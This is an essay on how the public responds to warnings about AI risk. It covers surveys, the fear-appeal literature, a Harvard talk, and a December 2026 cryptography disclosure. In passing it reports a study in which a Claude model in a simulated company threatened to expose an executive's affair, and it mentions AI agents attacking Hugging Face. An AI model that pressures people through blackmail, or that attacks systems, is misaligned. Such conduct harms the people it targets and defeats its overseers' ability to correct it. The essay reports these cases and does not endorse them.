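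The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. That drop would fit the complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. But in the third experiment, which repeated the measurement with a larger sample, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Given the uncertainty in that result, the true effect could be a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so a small distraction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

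Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. This is some evidence that one frightening article won't make the public forget about problems like biased software. In the Quinnipiac polls, opinion about AI in daily life also hardly changed after a month of warnings about AI's threat to human survival.

The experiments can't show whether the warnings distract institutions. A legislature has limited time, and a fund that pays for research on rogue agents may have less money for research on discrimination, even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes effects on individuals from effects on institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook harms that are already documented.

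### Eight pages of warning

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied both the wording of texts about AI and the effect of a much longer warning. They asked Americans without a background in computing for their opinions before and after reading seven or eight pages. They kept only the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine questions about the reading correctly.

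Four groups read neutral explanations of either the models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. For each subject, one group's text described the system in human terms and the other's did not. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

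This difference had little or no effect. With both subjects combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. The measures included whom people held responsible when AI caused harm, where one would expect a difference if Moody's worry about the word "rogue" were right. But participants read calm explanations, and only once. None of them read about a break-in, and "rogue" is more accusatory than "think".

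A fifth group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It combined parts of a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and an Anthropic report in which a Claude model in a simulated company threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

After reading it, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how much more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. For fear of losing control over AI, it was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

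That last result is odd, since much of the packet was about loss of control. The change in questions probably explains it. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked about loss of control with different statements before and after the reading. The first statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were much stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, including among people who had only read about film recommendations.

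Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday readers had changed, and did not compare them with the other groups. The table gives a rough comparison based on their published averages. The figures for neutral texts combine the four other groups, weighted by size, and all changes are on five-point scales.

| Topic | Same questions before and after? | Change after the Doomsday packet | Change after neutral texts |
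|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | Yes | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | No | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | No | −0.14 | −0.55 |

Readers of neutral texts became more confident in safety testing, so the packet probably reduced confidence by more than the simple before-and-after difference of 0.32 points. The packet's readers also kept more of their fear of losing control than the other readers did, which suggests that the warning raised that fear after all. The size of this effect is unclear, because the gap is about 0.2 points compared with people who read about chatbot models and almost 0.6 compared with people who read about recommendations.

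The Doomsday group was also small, and everyone answered the second set of questions right after reading the packet. People may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although they reported a lower opinion of AI overall without changing their views on whether it would replace human workers.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports whether the audience's opinions changed.

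The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The 89 people who answered both before and after chose among seven ranges. Of these, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. Their median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

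People who said they had heard little about the subject changed most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to weigh the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard Soares's argument before, which would have given them less reason to change their minds.

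The event had no comparison group, and its audience was unusual. People who attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone are probably worried already. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in 2023. About half of the audience are missing from the results because they didn't complete both surveys. The anonymous poll reduced the pressure to agree with a speaker still in the room, but some people may have felt it anyway. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write up the results.

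An hour-long talk by a committed advocate raised a sympathetic audience's average estimate by six points. In 2023, AI researchers answering a similar question, which did not assume that nobody would intervene, gave a median of 5%. That is far below the audience's average before the talk, so the talk accounts for very little of the difference between the two groups.

None of the three teams asked people again weeks later, so their results don't show whether a warning's effect fades as soon as people return to their own worries or whether it prepares them to take the next warning more seriously. This matters for judging the effect of September's warnings, which people heard repeatedly over several weeks and from different sources.

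### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Seventy-four percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Yet the most detailed warning that month came from one of those leaders, Amodei. Redmiles and colleagues found that many people accept computer security advice because they trust its source, which suggests that Amodei was a poor messenger. But people expect a company to praise its products, so if its chief executive calls them dangerous, a listener may reason that he wouldn't admit it unless it were true.

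Another listener may take the warning as an advertisement. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as a common criticism from people who care most about present harms, who think talk of extinction suits technology companies. On this view, a company that says its next model might take over the internet is also saying that the model will be extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Strict safety rules can be harder for small competitors to afford, and a government focused on extinction risk may have less time for lawsuits about copied books.

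A commercial motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. METR's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be the same even if Amodei had every commercial reason to mention it. The idea that warnings are marketing also explains some of them badly. Coxon gave up his job, and it's hard to see how Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan could help sell anything. If predictions of disaster were good for business, Zuckerberg would probably make them too.

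The advertising explanation is more convincing when a chief executive calls for everyone to slow down, because a slowdown that binds all companies equally might help the leaders stay ahead. Checking whether a company accepts burdens it could have avoided is more useful than guessing at its motives. If outside evaluators do get their badges and laptops, and publish findings that embarrass the companies hosting them, the advertising explanation will look weaker.

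None of the three teams compared the effects of different messengers. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite every headline in the style of the *New York Times*, which kept differences in style from affecting the results but also removed any difference in who seemed to be speaking. The Doomsday packet combined material from a nonprofit, a newspaper and an AI company, and the Harvard audience heard one speaker.

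A researcher could give everyone the same warning but randomly tell them it came from a chief executive, an employee who had resigned, a university scientist or a government agency. If a distrusted source halved the 0.28-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found, and answers varied by a typical amount for a five-point scale, the researcher would need about a thousand people per source to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

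Politicians are also messengers, and opinion has moved differently in the two American parties. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, a gap of nine points. In October, the Associated Press and NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed, a gap of roughly 25 points. Comparing the gap within each poll reduces the problem of comparing different pollsters but doesn't eliminate it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

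Politics didn't always divide people this way. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, and a Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern. The divide may have opened because Republicans followed Trump when he opposed a slowdown, or because Democrats grew more worried with him in charge, since 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. In October, most Democrats and most Republicans still thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control.

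## When does fear lead to action, and when to fatalism?

People who believe that AI is dangerous may agree on a code word with their families, stop reading the news, or conclude that the outcome is inevitable. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1950s, mostly by showing people frightening messages about smoking, disease or road accidents and recording their responses. In two of the main theories, people weigh the threat and then ask whether they can do anything about it.

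### Weighing the threat and the remedy

In his protection motivation theory, Rogers (1975) argued that people who read a frightening message judge how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response would work, and that these judgements together determine how strongly they want to protect themselves. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added a fourth judgement, whether readers believe they can carry out the response. They gave 153 student smokers made-up essays that varied on all four points. Students intended more strongly to quit when the essay described illness as more likely and quitting as more effective.

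How people combine these judgements matters. The earlier rule for deciding whether advice is worth following multiplies them, so a precaution that doesn't work has no benefit, however terrible the threat. Some older theories of motivation also multiply their factors, so motivation disappears if either is zero, as Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains.

In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) told 89 students about a hypothetical danger and asked what they intended to do. He varied how harmful and likely the danger was and how well the recommended response worked. The students seemed to add these factors instead of multiplying them. Someone who adds them can be frightened into following nearly useless advice, because a greater danger makes up for a weaker response. This may help explain why people misdirect their effort.

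Neither rule explains how a frightening message could make people less careful. Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* partly to explain such failures. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the process roughly like this:

1. A person judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing.
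2. If it seems serious, she becomes frightened and asks whether she could do something that works. If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on experience and on what she already believes.
3. If she thinks she can deal with the threat, she tries to control the danger, for example by changing a habit.
4. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the sender is manipulating her.

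People react more strongly the greater the threat, but whether they act or give up depends on their confidence in the remedy. Witte calls the point where the threat begins to outweigh the remedy the critical point. Someone with complete confidence in the remedy never reaches it, so more fear makes them more determined to act. Someone with no confidence reaches it at once, and someone with moderate confidence does more as the threat grows until they reach it, then gives up. Fatalism is one way of giving up, and Witte's example is a person who thinks it's too late to prevent skin cancer.

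### Four people who get the same warning

Suppose four customers receive the bank's warning about cloned voices. Witte's model predicts a different reason for each customer's response, though three of the responses would look similar to an observer.

| Customer | Sense of threat | Belief in a remedy | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother with savings, whose grandson posts videos of himself | High | High: she has practised hanging up and calling back | She agrees on a code word and uses it |
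| A widower who has read a great deal about fraud | High | Low: he thinks the thieves would only try another trick | He throws the bank's letters away unopened |
| A shopkeeper who is sure he would recognise his daughter's voice | Low | High: he knows that he could call her back | He does nothing |
| A man who thinks criminals only copy celebrities | Low | Low: he has never heard of a remedy | He does nothing |

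If the bank played the shopkeeper a convincing cloned voice, he would probably start calling back, because he already knows how. The same recording could leave the man who thinks only of celebrities frightened and without a remedy, like the widower, unless the bank told him about calling back at the same time. A more frightening story wouldn't help the widower, who needs evidence that calling back works.

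A bank can't tell three customers apart if it knows only that none of them took precautions. Witte may have misjudged in a similar way why people didn't act on radon. She treated it as a threat that people took too lightly even though the remedy was easy, since tests were simple and cheap. But half of the people Bostrom's team interviewed couldn't name any way to reduce radon, so their belief in a remedy was probably low too.

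Witte thought that people tend to feel highly threatened by hazards they both dread and poorly understand, such as nuclear accidents, and to have little belief in a remedy. An AI that escapes human control would probably be another such hazard. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European officials tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected, and 43% wanted to know how accidents were prevented and what radioactivity would do to them. A warning about AI that covers only the odds of catastrophe would leave out much of what those French residents wanted to know.

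The model also fits such hazards less well because Witte counted angry protest by a reactor's neighbours, like denial, as a way of controlling fear rather than the danger. But protest can persuade a government to close a reactor or improve it, and neighbours can do little else about the danger. The same is true of AI, so a researcher who used Witte's categories unchanged might record a useful protective action as a failure to cope.

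### Do frightening messages backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments with 27,372 people in 248 samples. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw the more frightening message would be more in line with the advice than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

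Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they also told people that the advice would work or that they could follow it, and still had an effect of 0.21 when they did neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that a remedy makes fear more effective, and reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

They also tested whether a message can be too frightening. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderately and highly frightening messages, the difference was −0.05, with a range of uncertainty from −0.34 to 0.24. The extra fear had no clear benefit or harm, so the result doesn't clearly support the idea that fear backfires above a certain level. It also gives campaigners little reason to make an already frightening message more frightening.

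These averages don't quite test the widower's situation, because a message can leave out the remedy without making people doubt that there is one. Most smokers know they could quit, whether or not a poster tells them. Some experiments did vary the remedy itself. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had an effect of 0.81 with a strong remedy and −0.01 with a weak one. In a small study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, the effects were 1.40 and −0.60. But in Wurtele and Maddux's study, a frightening message about exercise worked better when it gave no encouragement (1.42) than when it told people both that exercise would work and that they could manage it (1.22).

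Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated messages that left out the remedy from messages that disparaged it. Only eight comparisons, with 543 people in total, used messages that described the remedy as both ineffective and difficult. Their estimate of the extra effect of combining the two was −0.24, but the uncertainty range was −0.62 to 0.13, so a real backfire is possible. Researchers rarely run such experiments, probably because they consider it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves.

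*Threatening communication* is more critical of fear appeals. It covers only six studies, all of which varied threat and remedy independently and measured what people did. Threat had an effect (0.31) only when people had a good remedy, and the remedy had an effect (0.71) only when the threat was high. This is what one would expect if people multiply threat by remedy, so that fear with no remedy achieves nothing. The larger analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues fits better with people adding the two, but it mixes behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Both analyses found that a remedy helps, so writers have reason to include one whether people add or multiply.

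Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that an action was effective, but telling people that they were able to do it added no measurable benefit, although both theories predict that it should. The question is still fairly open because only one study, on exercise, had varied the two kinds of encouragement separately. Telling someone she can easily do something is also different from helping her practise. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín, who worked on both of the larger analyses, expected training in the necessary skills to work better than fear alone. For a grandmother, that might mean having her grandson phone her, pretend to be in trouble and beg her not to hang up.

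Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21). This is a reason to ask families to agree on a code word rather than to check every medical answer for years, though they still have to remember the word.

This evidence has limits when applied to AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's data concerned health, and students made up a large share of the participants. The environment is probably the closest topic to AI catastrophe, because there too one person's precautions do little for that person. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 across 11 environmental comparisons, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics and no reliable difference between topics, so it's unclear how much weaker fear appeals are for shared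 risks.

Few researchers measure what people actually do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to whether they did.

### Messages that mention death

A warning about extinction can hardly avoid mentioning death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people protect their self-esteem to feel less anxious. If so, mentioning death should strengthen a message that recommends something people feel good about, such as exercise, and weaken one that attacks something they're proud of, such as their driving. An engineer who is proud of building AI might then respond to talk of extinction by defending the work.

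Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that their data didn't support the theory, but the averages differed in the direction it predicts. When the advice threatened people's self-esteem, messages that mentioned death had an effect of −0.11 and those that didn't had an effect of 0.48. The researchers saw no real difference because the two ranges of uncertainty overlapped, though two averages can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap a little. Compared directly, these two averages have a gap that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. However, the researchers report that another method of analysis also supported their conclusion, and the 0.48 figure rests on only six samples. These results neither clearly support nor clearly refute the theory.

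### From sharing to doing

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than smoking, because nobody can prevent it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also offered participants a tedious task, searching through numbers for particular combinations, and paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

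The message designed to cause negative emotions raised people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. Other interventions produced the largest gains in belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%). None of the 11 interventions got people to plant more trees, and four, including the negative-emotion message, reduced planting.

Fear may not have caused that drop. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent more time on the survey may have been less willing to do a dull task. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased planting, but the one that caused negative emotions wasn't among them. Someone who judges a frightening video about AI by how often people share it could therefore mistake an easy response for one that takes effort.

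Fear can accompany a stronger intention to act. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,624 Americans to one of 17 exercises or to none. The exercise that most increased people's intention to act had them imagine living through a bad future that action could have prevented. It also made them more afraid and angry, and they rated the risk higher. The exercise combined a threat with the idea of a remedy.

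By contrast, telling people how much various actions would reduce emissions convinced them that the actions mattered but didn't make them intend to do more, which seems to conflict with what Bigsby and Albarracín found. One possible reason is that the survey asked how much good an action would do if many people took it. Someone may believe that flying less would help if millions did it, but doubt that millions will. A smoker benefits from quitting even if no one else quits. Acting on AI risk is more like flying less than like quitting smoking, because its effect also depends on what others do. Sinclair's team measured only intentions, so even the successful exercise may not have changed what people did.

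Making a risk feel close doesn't guarantee a change of opinion either. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment concerned cuts to science funding and another concerned cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story, writing one made the problems feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. Support for action rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. This may matter for warnings about AI, since opinion about it has become more divided by party since 2023.

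### Fear and hope in articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

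The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Only a third as many people as in the control group called the risk of extinction extremely low, and the share who called it extremely high rose from 2% to 9%. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. It would probably have raised readers' estimate of the risk further if they had found it as credible as the other articles.

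All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, but so were readers who thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article did more to create that belief. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly strengthened readers' intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them.

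The student warned against relying too heavily on these results. The study was a first attempt, done over one summer. It had too many tests, no firm hypotheses for some of them, and some uncertainty about which analysis to use. The student also wrote only one article for each emotion, so something other than fear or hope may have caused the differences.

Still, the frightening article gave readers little reason to think that anyone could solve the problem, and they didn't turn against regulation. That agrees with Tannenbaum's finding that frightening people without offering a remedy doesn't usually backfire. But people answered soon after reading, and someone frightened into supporting a pause could still avoid the subject later. Witte's model is largely about that kind of avoidance.

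Warnings about AI can also weaken belief in the remedy while increasing the sense of threat. People who read the Doomsday packet in Hou's experiment became less confident in safety testing, and the September 2026 warnings may have had a similar effect. A bank can honestly tell its customers that hanging up is a good idea, but someone who warns of losing control over AI can't honestly promise that regulation will prevent it. They can at least explain which measures might reduce the risk and how uncertain those measures are.

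*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyzes 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. According to software that estimated the emotions in each post, fear was highest in posts about losing control or autonomy and about technical risks. The most common subject, though, was people's difficulty in limiting their own chatbot use. The posters chose to join these forums, so they don't represent the public. Fear in a post also isn't a sign of resignation, since someone who has given up entirely has little reason to post.

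### Stockpiles and pensions

Even when fear leads people to drastic action, it isn't always clear what they are afraid of. Viral posts were already urging people to stock up before the technology outages of November 2026. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) lists AI as one of several causes of the anxiety, along with war, health costs and money worries. Michael Mills, who has spent more than a decade studying people who prepare for disasters, told Walker that they are mostly reacting to general uncertainty rather than one particular catastrophe.

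Mills also described the movement as historically right-leaning in the United States. Its members' fears grew under Presidents Obama and Biden, and some became less afraid after Trump won in 2016. Part of the fear must depend on who is in charge, because the chance of a pandemic or a dangerous AI system doesn't change that much when an election is decided.

Whether stocking up on supplies controls the danger or only the fear depends on the danger a person has in mind. Mills distinguishes ordinary readiness for emergencies from preparing for disasters that last weeks or months. A full pantry would do almost nothing against an AI that had escaped human control. It might make its owner feel better, which could be harmless or could keep them from doing something more useful.

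Even a 50% chance of catastrophe may not justify giving up on the future. Suppose a 40-year-old woman stops paying into her pension because she believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires at 65. If her savings earned 5% a year after inflation, every $100 she put in now would grow to about $339 by then. Allowing for a 50% chance that she never gets to spend it, that is worth about $169 on average. The average would fall below $100 only if she put the chance of catastrophe above about 70%. At 5%, the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023, it would be about $322.

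Even above 70%, she might want some savings, because without them she would be poor at 65 if she survived. She has a better case for saving less than for saving nothing. She might also stop saving because she expects AI to make everyone rich, but that is optimism, which has its own risks.

### Resignation that makes sense

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, was roughly right about his own influence. If a woman spends the evening with her children instead of writing to her representative, because she knows one letter would barely change the risk, she has made a reasonable judgement. She hasn't denied the danger or avoided thinking about it.

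Fatalists believe both that they can't prevent a harm and that it will happen. The second belief doesn't follow from the first. A farmer can't stop a hailstorm, but most days pass without one. One person's inability to prevent a harm also doesn't mean that nobody can, since a government has powers over an AI company that a truck driver lacks.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change the person's mind. If the woman with children would write the letter once she learned that her representative was undecided and a close vote was coming, her inaction depends on the facts. The widower throws away the bank's letters, so he can't learn that calling back works, which might give him hope. He would probably call himself a realist, but in Witte's terms he is controlling his fear.

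It also matters whether resignation spreads to things that people do control. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years still has at least a 50% chance of surviving that long, and she still needs to check drug doses and keep thieves out of her bank account. Precautions that help within a year keep almost all their value. If she stops taking them because she thinks everyone is doomed, she is making a bad decision even if her estimate of the risk is correct.

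Asking people how worried they are can't distinguish the fatalist from the woman with children, because both could answer "very". Pollsters could ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is, whether they could do anything to prevent it, and whether governments or companies could. Someone who answers "likely, no, no" may be a fatalist or may have thought hard about the subject. Someone who answers "likely, no, yes" thinks governments or companies could prevent a catastrophe but sees no way to help make that happen, and a more frightening warning wouldn't show her one.

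## What can one person usefully do about a risk that no individual controls?

In December 2026 the public heard a warning about a danger that only governments and companies could fix. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that scrambles data, such as a card number on its way to a bank, so that only the intended recipient can read it. The companies' joint statement, published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), did not reveal their methods or name the affected forms of encryption.

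### A warning addressed to somebody else

Rumours had been spreading for a week by then. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer had posted a link to an unpublished statement by a panel of cryptographers. Elon Musk then said he was hearing that an AI lab might have cracked RSA, a widely used encryption method, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began reviewing the claim.

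*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) explains that the panel's statement described a theoretical oddity in newer encryption methods, with no practical effect. The rumours were right that AI companies had found something, but they had started from an unrelated document.

On December 2 the US government confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Officials said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but they wanted organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography. This is meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break older encryption. It relies on different mathematics, so it doesn't share the new weaknesses either. Eight technology companies backed the request the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition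 to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

| Who | Request or promise |
|---|---|
| Operators and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive networks | Speed up the switch immediately and remove several unapproved encryption methods |
| Other organisations | Switch as soon as possible |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Finish in 2027 instead of 2029 |
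| Ordinary people | Nothing |

Ordinary people can still help a little by installing updates. A browser and a bank have to use an encryption method that both support. Suppose 90% of customers have an up-to-date browser and half of the banks have switched to a new method. If the two are unrelated, the new method protects 45% of connections. Updating every remaining customer's browser would raise that to 50%, while switching every remaining bank would raise it to 90%.

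Skinner's *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption* quotes two more tips: retire phones and routers that no longer get updates, because they will never receive the new protection, and stop emailing scans of passports and tax returns. Attackers can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once they know how, so a later update can't protect documents they have already copied.

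Other advice had less to do with the warning. *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* (Scribner, 2026) recommended turning on updates and two-factor authentication on the first day, dealing with passwords and backups on the next, and leaving family code words and paid services for last. Ranking the tips this way improves on most lists. But a code word does nothing about weak encryption, and identity-theft monitoring, which costs $10 to $20 a month, only watches for one possible result of a flaw that other companies have to fix.

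### What the public did with it

Some people responded to a warning about quantum computing by selling their cryptocurrency. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reported that Bitcoin fell 14% in a day, from more than $59,000 to about $51,000, before climbing back above $54,000. Anyone who sold at the bottom and bought back in that morning had to pay about 6% more. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, so its owners had some reason to worry. The price had also been falling since early September, so the warning accounts for only part of the longer decline.

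Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value within 24 hours. She blames the lack of detail, which left prominent people to supply their own interpretations. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Yet in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly.

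Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next warning. In October, a similar panic about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had faded when the flaws proved harder to exploit than first feared. The encryption warning may look false even if it was right. If companies switch in time and nothing happens, someone who remembers only the panic will conclude there was never a danger.

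Criminals can also use the warning. A security researcher told Skinner to expect scam calls about an "urgent security upgrade" or moving retirement savings somewhere safe. For the grandmother with savings, such a call may be a bigger danger than the weak encryption, and her habit of hanging up and calling back protects against it.

### Do tips let companies off the hook?

Skinner's article gives readers about ten precautions. It also quotes Chenkai Weng, a cryptography researcher, who saw no mechanism to force companies to switch encryption, even though earlier replacements of outdated encryption took years.

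Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticised this division of labour in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). An individual-level remedy (the i-frame) helps people behave better within the existing system, for example by reminding them to save for retirement. A system-level remedy (the s-frame) changes the rules, prices or products, for example by making employers pay into pensions. Chater and Loewenstein, both behavioural scientists, had long favoured individual-level remedies but came to think this was a mistake. They argue that these remedies have had modest results and draw attention and support away from laws and taxes that would do more. They add that companies opposed to regulation have promoted individual-level remedies for that purpose, as when the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

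Parts of this argument fit AI well. When a chatbot company tells users to check important information, it shifts the burden of its errors from itself to the people least able to reduce them. But that doesn't make the tips bad. A grandmother can't wait for Congress to regulate phone calls, and a tip distracts only if she or her representative would otherwise have done something better.

Experiments on climate policy have tested whether small steps reduce support for larger ones. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found across six experiments that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. The loss of support disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that having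 people think about their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

The two results are compatible. People seem to drop the stronger remedy when they think the weaker one has solved the problem. A bank or newspaper could therefore give its tip and state its limits in the same sentence, such as "Update your browser, which will protect you only if your bank has switched too." Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI. The public already assigns most responsibility for AI to governments and companies, and may be harder to distract.

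Some people seem to take on too much themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that people in focus groups cared deeply about AI's effect on jobs but rarely connected it to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A clerk can learn new software, but if AI halves the number of clerks her industry needs, her training mostly changes which clerks lose their jobs.

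### Why agreement doesn't become law

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, but they may still vote based on prices or health care. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When the public gives an issue low priority, the researchers argue, lobbyists and officials decide it more than voters do.

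The German survey *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) found even less interest in the questions that specialists discuss. When asked what concerned them, hardly anyone mentioned the fairness or transparency of AI systems. People talked mostly about particular uses of AI.

Salience may have risen since the warnings of September 2026, but it matters for the same reason. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want strict AI rules, but only two of them would change their vote over the issue. If a company that opposes the rules can pay for advertisements on other subjects that win over three voters, a candidate who sides with the company loses two votes and gains three.

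A voter has other ways to influence policy, and the evidence for them varies.

A single vote almost never decides an election, and it applies to every issue at once, not just AI. A vote has the most influence on AI policy when the race is close and the candidates disagree about AI.

**Contacting a representative.** In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive calls from 22, 33 or 65 constituents about an anti-bullying bill, or no calls. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Divided equally, that is 0.2 to 0.5 points per caller, a large effect for a few minutes' work. But the bill was already coming to a vote, and few legislators strongly oppose efforts to stop bullying. A letter about losing control of AI, sent when no bill exists, probably does much less.

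One person can join a group, which can arrange for 22 people to call in the same week. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. This shows that groups can succeed, but not how often, because the research leaves out groups that achieved nothing.

Workplace and school rules affect fewer people but are easier to change. Video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for more than ten months, and in 2025 won a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of them. A parent can ask a school which chatbots it lets pupils use, although there is little evidence on how often such requests work.

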